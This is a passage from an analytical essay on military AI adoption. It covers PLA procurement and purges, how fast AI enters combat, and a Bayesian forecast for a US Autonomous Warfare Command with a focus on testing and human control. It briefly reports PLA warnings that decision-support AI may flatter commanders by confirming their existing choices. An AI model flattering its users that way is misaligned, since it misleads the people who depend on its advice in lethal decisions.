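| **Important shift in warfare** | No major change in 1977 | Major changes in 1956, 1980 and 1993 |

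The timing of China's changes in strategy fits Posen's theory poorly. China faced a clear Soviet threat from 1969 but didn't adopt a new strategy for it until 1980. Arguably the most radical change came in 1993, when China's leaders considered the region less threatening than at any time since 1949. MIT's *The (evolving) art of war* describes how the political upheaval of the Cultural Revolution kept China from responding to outside threats. Mao, a civilian leader, did intervene in 1964, but his strategy returned to the mobile and guerrilla warfare of the civil war, which shows that intervention can move a force backward.

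The evidence is limited because there are only three major changes to study, and Fravel acknowledges that party unity is hard to measure. The argument explains when China adopts a strategy, but not whether the PLA carries it out well. It also doesn't cover nuclear strategy, which the party has never delegated to officers. Party leaders and civilian scientists have played the central role there. If the party came to see AI command systems as similarly sensitive, it might keep decisions about them to itself too.

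Civilian leaders have also promoted command technology without changing strategy. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces the PLA's work on automated command to a pilot project that Premier Zhou Enlai approved in 1973, when political divisions blocked a major new strategy. Xi Jinping set modernization goals for 2020 in a 2017 party speech, including progress in the use of networks and data, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Party support for AI projects is therefore not in itself evidence that the PLA is about to change how it fights.

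The war in Ukraine probably meets Fravel's first condition, since it involves Russia and has shown the importance of drones. His second condition, party unity, is harder to judge. On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the party's Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint operations. By August only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained of the commission's seven members. This could count as unity if it means that Xi faces little opposition. But Fravel's mechanism depends on experienced officers whom the party trusts with military planning, and Xi has been removing them. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect a successful change in strategy than party unity alone would suggest.

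### Does the party's wish for control favor automation?

Leaders who distrust their officers have a reason to want machines that make them less dependent on those officers. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that this would make military AI attractive to autocracies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) offers some support. It examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

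*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by the same researchers, adds that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its officers. These claims go further than the purchasing requests can show. Most requests were for small projects lasting three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than systems in wide use. The public requests also exclude classified work.

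By contrast, the PLA's official newspaper insisted on 31 December 2024 that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment," according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The PLA newspaper has also warned that AI systems may flatter commanders by confirming choices they have already made, the South China Morning Post reports.

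Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to count articles asserting a human commander's final authority over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than all articles mentioning AI and related subjects, which rose from 967 to 2,513. They defended commanders mainly on military grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and seldom appealed to party control.

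These articles show what the PLA is willing to say officially, not what its officers believe or how its software works. They may also serve officers' interests, since defending the commander's role protects the officer corps from algorithms and political leaders. Such resistance would be based on status, but it could still help preserve human authority over attacks.

The purges weaken this protection. An officer who has watched superiors disappear may hesitate to reject a recommendation from a system that Xi supports. The same fear can also make the system's advice unreliable. If units try to please their superiors by exaggerating how ready they are, software that plans operations from their reports will assign them tasks they cannot perform. In late 2025 the commission issued rules that warned against "fabricated training results," so the leadership knows about false reporting. Lim found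 no article that connected pressure from the purges with bad data for military AI. Systems that identify ships or aircraft directly from sensors should be much less affected.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, considers AI-enabled command a distant prospect and lists political risk among the obstacles. Outsiders cannot reliably measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Because the party wants control, it will probably favor software that lets senior leaders watch and direct units more closely, and restrain systems that might act without their permission. In that case, humans would still authorize actions, but the decisions would move to higher ranks, away from the officers who know most about the fighting.

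This forecast would be wrong if the PLA allowed software to issue combat orders without a commander's approval, or if Xi rebuilt the commission with experienced officers and gave them real freedom to plan. Outsiders might not learn of either change for years.

### Has AI escaped the usual lag?

Armed forces have often taken years to work out how to use a new technology. Kreps argues that AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed. The first Maven software went from training to live use in under a year, and India deployed its Akashteer air defense system in 2024 before finishing the procedures for using it. She identifies four routes to adoption: official programs, military exercises, unofficial use by individual units, and updates during a campaign. Only the last requires a war, so if she is right, militaries at peace could also adopt AI within months.

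Kreps does not think this speed is safe on its own. She warns that training and oversight are falling behind, and that investigators may not be able to reconstruct why a system recommended a strike. She wants every recommendation to include a record of the software version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence.

However, her comparison with older weapons mixes two measures: first use in combat and change in how a force plans to fight. Laser-guided bombs also reached combat fairly quickly, in Vietnam, but took years to become central to operations. AI has not clearly avoided that delay, since Steckler finds that it has not changed the way America fights.

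The US Army's experience in Iraq shows how wartime practice can fade. In 2006 Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache helicopters, and a brigade commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The task force succeeded by experimenting constantly and choosing aircraft to suit each mission. The Army later reduced the idea to a drone that assisted helicopter pilots. In 2016 the general in charge of Army aviation's training center was asked about buying more drones and replied, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Officers responsible for manned aircraft still controlled what happened to the new method after combat had shown its value.

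Equipment is therefore easier to copy from a war than the organization that made it useful. The US Army now teaches a three-week course on small attack drones, and Marine Corps courses last two to fifteen days. These courses may be a good start, but they are much shorter than the three months Ukrainian pilots need.

Ukraine's approval times are even riskier to copy. A peacetime force that adopts a two-week review lacks the daily combat that would expose what the review missed. It needs realistic trials to replace that feedback, including some against people trying to jam or deceive the system.

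Forecasts for a military at peace should give separate dates for first use, widespread issue to units, and a change in war plans. With AI, first use may well come within months. Widespread issue will depend on money, suppliers and training, and a change in war plans will probably still take many years unless leaders fear defeat. Kreps's argument would have much more support if a peacetime force rewrote its doctrine and reorganized its main combat units around AI within two or three years of first using it.

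## A worked forecast: the US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for the US military's drones and robots. It suits a worked forecast because the Pentagon has set an opening date, and because the command would take money and authority from services that have their own plans for drones.

### What Hegseth announced

In the US military, the services recruit, train and equip people, while combatant commands direct forces from several services in operations. The new headquarters would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Weeks, 2026). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities." These include powers over manpower, budget and acquisition, according to *Hegseth's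 Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept. Former defense officials told The Intercept that the plans invited waste, fraud and abuse.

The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. It also includes "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The wording Vincent quotes does not mention testing or human judgment, but a one-sentence mission would not normally cover either.

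Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons together, with more spending decisions made close to the front. The command would therefore both buy weapons and use them. People who fight with a weapon have good reason to stop buying it if it fails, as Ukrainian units do. But the headquarters would also judge its own purchases, and it might resist outside evaluation.

A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led development of uncrewed systems for special operations. Both resemble the mavericks in Posen's theory, since a civilian leader picked them from outside the usual hierarchy. Rosen would doubt that either could protect a young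 officer's career, so the choice of a four-star commander matters more.

Each service will also set up a component command, a headquarters that supplies its forces to the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army moved quickly, and by 9 October it had a new command of its own that planned to simplify the buying of autonomous weapons, according to Myers (2026) in *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*. The Army may have been carrying out Hegseth's wishes or claiming part of the mission before another service did.

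Both Vincent and Weeks report that the command needs approval from Congress. Its service-like authorities most clearly need that approval, because existing law already lets a president establish combatant commands. Congress may well agree, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a four-star command for robot warfare in its draft defense bill in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). Money is less certain. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up funds were supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill's passage was in doubt.

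*The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command* (Punaro, 2026) looks back to the year when Congress reorganized the combatant commands and ordered the creation of Special Operations Command. That command, probably the closest precedent, has its own budget for special equipment and can buy weapons, but the services still run the promotion boards for its members. This suggests that a new command can get money and the authority to buy weapons without getting control of careers.

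Hegseth called the plan "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history," but he spoke during a long war with Iran, so the plan is not a pure test of theories about peacetime innovation. He also defended firing dozens of admirals and generals, according to The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026). Those dismissals may make senior officers slower to object in public, in which case their silence would be a poor sign of agreement.

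### The July reorganization of drone buying

Three months before the speech, Hegseth had put nearly all of the Pentagon's drone programs under one new official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the 29 June memo that created the post. The office covers small and medium-sized drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and counter-drone weapons, along with the AI and swarming software that guides them. It shares responsibility for underwater vehicles with the official in charge of submarines. The department's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms.

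The portfolio manager decides whether a weapon advances through development, can order the services to move money between programs, and can stop any system from reaching the field. The department's announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), described this as a consolidation of all uncrewed systems, but the services kept their largest programs. The Air Force still runs its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with fighters, and the Navy its MQ-25 tanker. The cultural theory could explain these exceptions, because they leave the services in charge of the drones closest to their most admired work. The separate approval process that the law already sets for large programs explains them just as well.

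Every part of the department must now clear its drone-related plans with the office before contacting lawmakers. In the 1990s the Air Force won full control of Predator by appealing to Congress against the defense secretary's decision, which would be harder under this rule. The rule should therefore speed up adoption. It could also stop a service from telling Congress that a rival's drone, or one the secretary favors, had failed its tests. Sapolsky argues that competing services expose each other's faults, but they would be less able to do so if they needed permission to contact lawmakers.

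The power to keep a system out of the field could be a strong safeguard. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave the office to West and Strasiser. In an open letter in October, they proposed to measure success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that can be produced at scale. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision," according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Still, someone judged mainly on how quickly weapons arrive will be reluctant to use a power that delays them.

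Hegseth's personnel rules favor the buyers too. The memo exempts the new office from hiring freezes and staff cuts and lets its head hire people directly. Hegseth signed it 13 months after ordering the cut to the independent testing office.

### The deadlines so far

West and Strasiser set four dates in their memo of 30 November.

| Date | Step | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics | Due, but not publicly confirmed |
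| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities | Not yet due |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander | Not yet due |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability | Not yet due |

The lack of public confirmation one day after the first deadline is almost no evidence that the Pentagon missed it, since the memo became public only through a leak. The June memo that created the portfolio manager's post also set deadlines. If Hegseth's announcement on 30 September counts as naming the portfolio manager, hiring was to begin by 30 October, an organizational plan was due by 29 November, and a full list of the programs moving to the office is due by 29 December. There is no public confirmation of the first two steps either.

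The Pentagon could meet most of these deadlines without changing much. A single meeting with congressional staff would count as conferring. By January, the Pentagon only has to send its choice to the president, and the Senate would still have to confirm the nominee. The Pentagon also decides what initial operational capability means, so it could declare success with a small headquarters and a few borrowed units.

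Funding is the harder part of meeting the opening date. That date is the first day of fiscal year 2028, and Congress often begins a fiscal year with a stopgap law that generally bars new programs. Unless Congress provides the money earlier, the command could open without its own budget. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's latest initiatives, even those with bipartisan support, to face a long process.

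### What each theory predicts

The forecasts below treat competition between and within the services as one theory. Each includes something an outsider could check and a date for checking it. The dates and thresholds are judgments, but fixing them in advance keeps the forecaster from adjusting them later to fit the result.

| Theory | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian intervention** | The command opens by 1 October 2027 with its own budget and a say over promotions | By the same date, senior civilians keep their review of autonomous weapons, but the testing office oversees fewer than half of the command's programs |
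| **Service competition** | The services buy drones quickly but protect their money and careers. In the budget request due in February 2028, at least two of them seek similar drones of their own | By 1 October 2028, at least two services test similar drones to different standards |
| **Organizational culture** | By 1 October 2028, most units under the command do surveillance, supply or base defense, while crewed units keep the main strike missions | By the same date, the command requires an officer to approve attacks but sets no minimum time or staff for checking targets |

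The civilian forecast rests on unusual agreement among the White House, the defense secretary and the Senate committee that adoption should be faster. The committee proposed a command of this kind before Hegseth did. The announcement itself can't count as a success for the theory, because it preceded this forecast.

The forecast from service competition is a harder test than it would have been a year ago, because the portfolio manager exists partly to prevent the services from buying duplicate systems. If two services still got their own versions of the same drone, rivalry would have overcome a strong central office. If they did not, the theory might still be right about what the services want while overestimating their ability to get it.

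All three theories predict that testing or checking will be weaker in practice than on paper. A fall in the share of weapons that independent testers examine would therefore support that shared prediction but do little to show which theory is right. The theories differ more clearly on who keeps power. Civilian intervention predicts that senior civilians will keep their power, service competition predicts that the services will keep separate test systems, and culture predicts that officers will keep the right to approve a strike.

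Some of the evidence will be hard to obtain. Budget requests are mostly public, but targeting rules are often classified, so a forecaster may have to rely on congressional hearings or leaks. If nobody can check a forecast by its date, the right verdict is "unknown," because secrecy is compatible with all three theories.

### One update in numbers

If the command opens on time with its own budget and a say over promotions, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their confidence in each theory. **The numbers below are illustrative** and do not come from data on past commands.

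In this forecast, "on time" means that the defense secretary declares initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. "Its own budget" means money that Congress provides for the command, through either the regular budget or a reconciliation bill, and that the services cannot divert. "A say over promotions" means a formal role in selecting officers. Monitoring the services' promotion boards would not count.

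Each theory starts with a weight of one third. The next step is to ask how likely the outcome would be if each theory were right:

- **Civilian intervention: 0.7.** Powerful civilians want the command, although they may fail to get the money or the law in time.
- **Service competition: 0.3.** The services might accept a new headquarters but would fight to keep control of careers.
- **Organizational culture: 0.2.** A service's promotions express its beliefs about who its real members are, so it would resist sharing them even if it lost no money.

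Multiplying each starting weight by the corresponding chance gives 0.233, 0.100 and 0.067, which add up to 0.4. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives new weights of about 0.58 for civilian intervention, 0.25 for service competition and 0.17 for culture.

The result is sensitive to the first estimate. Eager civilians might settle for a headquarters and a budget and leave promotions alone, which would be a reason to lower that estimate from 0.7 to 0.5. The weights would then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Civilian intervention would still lead, but by 20 percentage points instead of 33.

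A forecaster should also assign chances to the other possible outcomes now, before anyone knows which will happen.

| Outcome | Civilian intervention | Service competition | Culture | New weights, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on time with its own budget and a say over promotions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58, 0.25, 0.17 |
| Opens on time but lacks one or both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 |
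| Does not open on time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 |

The second row shows why the definition matters. If Hegseth held an opening ceremony on schedule but the services still controlled the money and promotions, the outcome would count against the civilian theory as defined here, even if he called it a victory for civilian leadership.

With equal starting weights, the table implies a 40 percent chance of the first outcome, 40 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third. Anyone who thinks an 80 percent chance of opening on time is too high should change the estimates before October 2027. The doubtful funding and the precedent of Special Operations Command are reasons to think the second outcome is somewhat more likely than the first.

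### Why the theories are not strict alternatives

Bayes' rule as used above assumes that exactly one of the three theories is true, but several can be true at once. Civilian pressure can set off a contest between services, and a service's culture can determine which tasks it offers to give up. Civilian pressure, competition between services and service culture all played a part in the fight over Predator.

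The assumption affects the arithmetic because the weights must add up to one. When the weight on civilian intervention rises from 0.33 to 0.58, the combined weight of the other two theories must fall, even if the services competed fiercely and officers kept every role they cared about. The 0.58 is therefore closer to a measure of how much to rely on the civilian theory, compared with the other two, in the next forecast of this kind. It is not the probability that the theory is true.

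Adding a fourth possibility, that several causes matter about equally, shows the problem. Suppose each of the four starts at one quarter and the outcome has a 0.5 chance under the mixed explanation. The new weights are about 0.41 for civilian intervention, 0.18 for service competition, 0.12 for culture and 0.29 for the mixture. The leading theory has dropped from 0.58 to 0.41, although the evidence is the same. The ratio between civilian intervention and service competition is still 7 to 3, so ratios like this one are safer to report than the weights.

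Counting related events separately can also exaggerate the result. A budget, a confirmed commander and an on-time opening would probably all come from the same political push. If a forecaster treated them as three independent successes, each with chances of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the weight on civilian intervention would rise to about 0.91, which is far too high for what is largely one piece of evidence.

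These figures don't measure human control, since the command could open on time whether it tests its weapons well or badly. A forecaster should keep a separate set of weights for control and update them only on evidence about control. Culture probably deserves a higher starting weight there, because it predicted better than the other theories which tasks pilots would keep on military drones.

### Signs to watch for control

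Directive 3000.09 leaves most testing to the military department that owns the weapon. The new command is not a military department, so the rules will have to specify who tests the weapons it buys for itself. Testers who report to the command's own commander are not independent, however realistic their trials are. On the rapid-acquisition pathway, the testing office oversees about one program in seven. If the office oversees a share of the command's programs well above that benchmark by October 2027, control is stronger than the theories suggest.

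Software needs a separate check because a program that directs many drones from a headquarters may fall outside the directive, even though the portfolio manager's responsibilities include swarming software. CSIS proposes that the revised directive cover such programs, which would bring the command's most influential systems under review. If the scope stays the same, the command could test each drone thoroughly but apply lighter rules to the program that coordinates them.

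The June memo makes the deputy secretary of defense the portfolio manager's boss, so the official who can waive senior review of an autonomous weapon is also responsible for delivering it quickly. This conflict of interest would be worse if the command could grant waivers itself. If Congress does not legislate and the secretary delegates powers to the command instead, a forecaster should check whether they include waivers.

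According to The Cipher Brief, critics see the requirement for senior approval as a temporary safeguard. A service can already avoid it by classifying a drone as semi-autonomous. A year without waivers could therefore mean the command followed the rules, or that it described most of its weapons as exempt. The number of weapons that went through senior review is a more useful figure than the number of waivers, and Congress can ask for it even if the details are secret.

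Congress has the most influence before it grants the new authorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. A law establishing the command would be a natural place for such a rule, and omitting it would be a bad sign for control. The Pentagon's plan to proceed without legislation if necessary reduces this influence, though lawmakers could still attach conditions to the command's funding.

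By January 2026 the testing office had regained only some of the positions it lost in the 2025 cut, while the portfolio manager can hire freely. Comparing the growth of the two offices is a simple test of priorities. If the buyers have added 100 people by October 2027 and the testers have added none, each tester will have more programs to cover, whatever the law requires. The same comparison applies to lawyers who review new weapons and analysts who check targets.

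Written procedures will show what those people are supposed to do. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague by itself for a drone crew to follow. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, has published draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine on AI targeting had not yet included any. If the new command issues procedures that specify how long a check should take and who may stop an attack, outsiders can judge the command against them.

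Two public events in early 2027 may provide the first answers. Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech, is due by about 28 January and will include an unclassified report. Two of its three directors, Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, run technology companies with an interest in military AI, so any strong recommendation on independent testing would be notable. The other event is the confirmation hearing for the command's first leader, where senators can question the nominee under oath about who will test the command's weapons and who can waive the rules.
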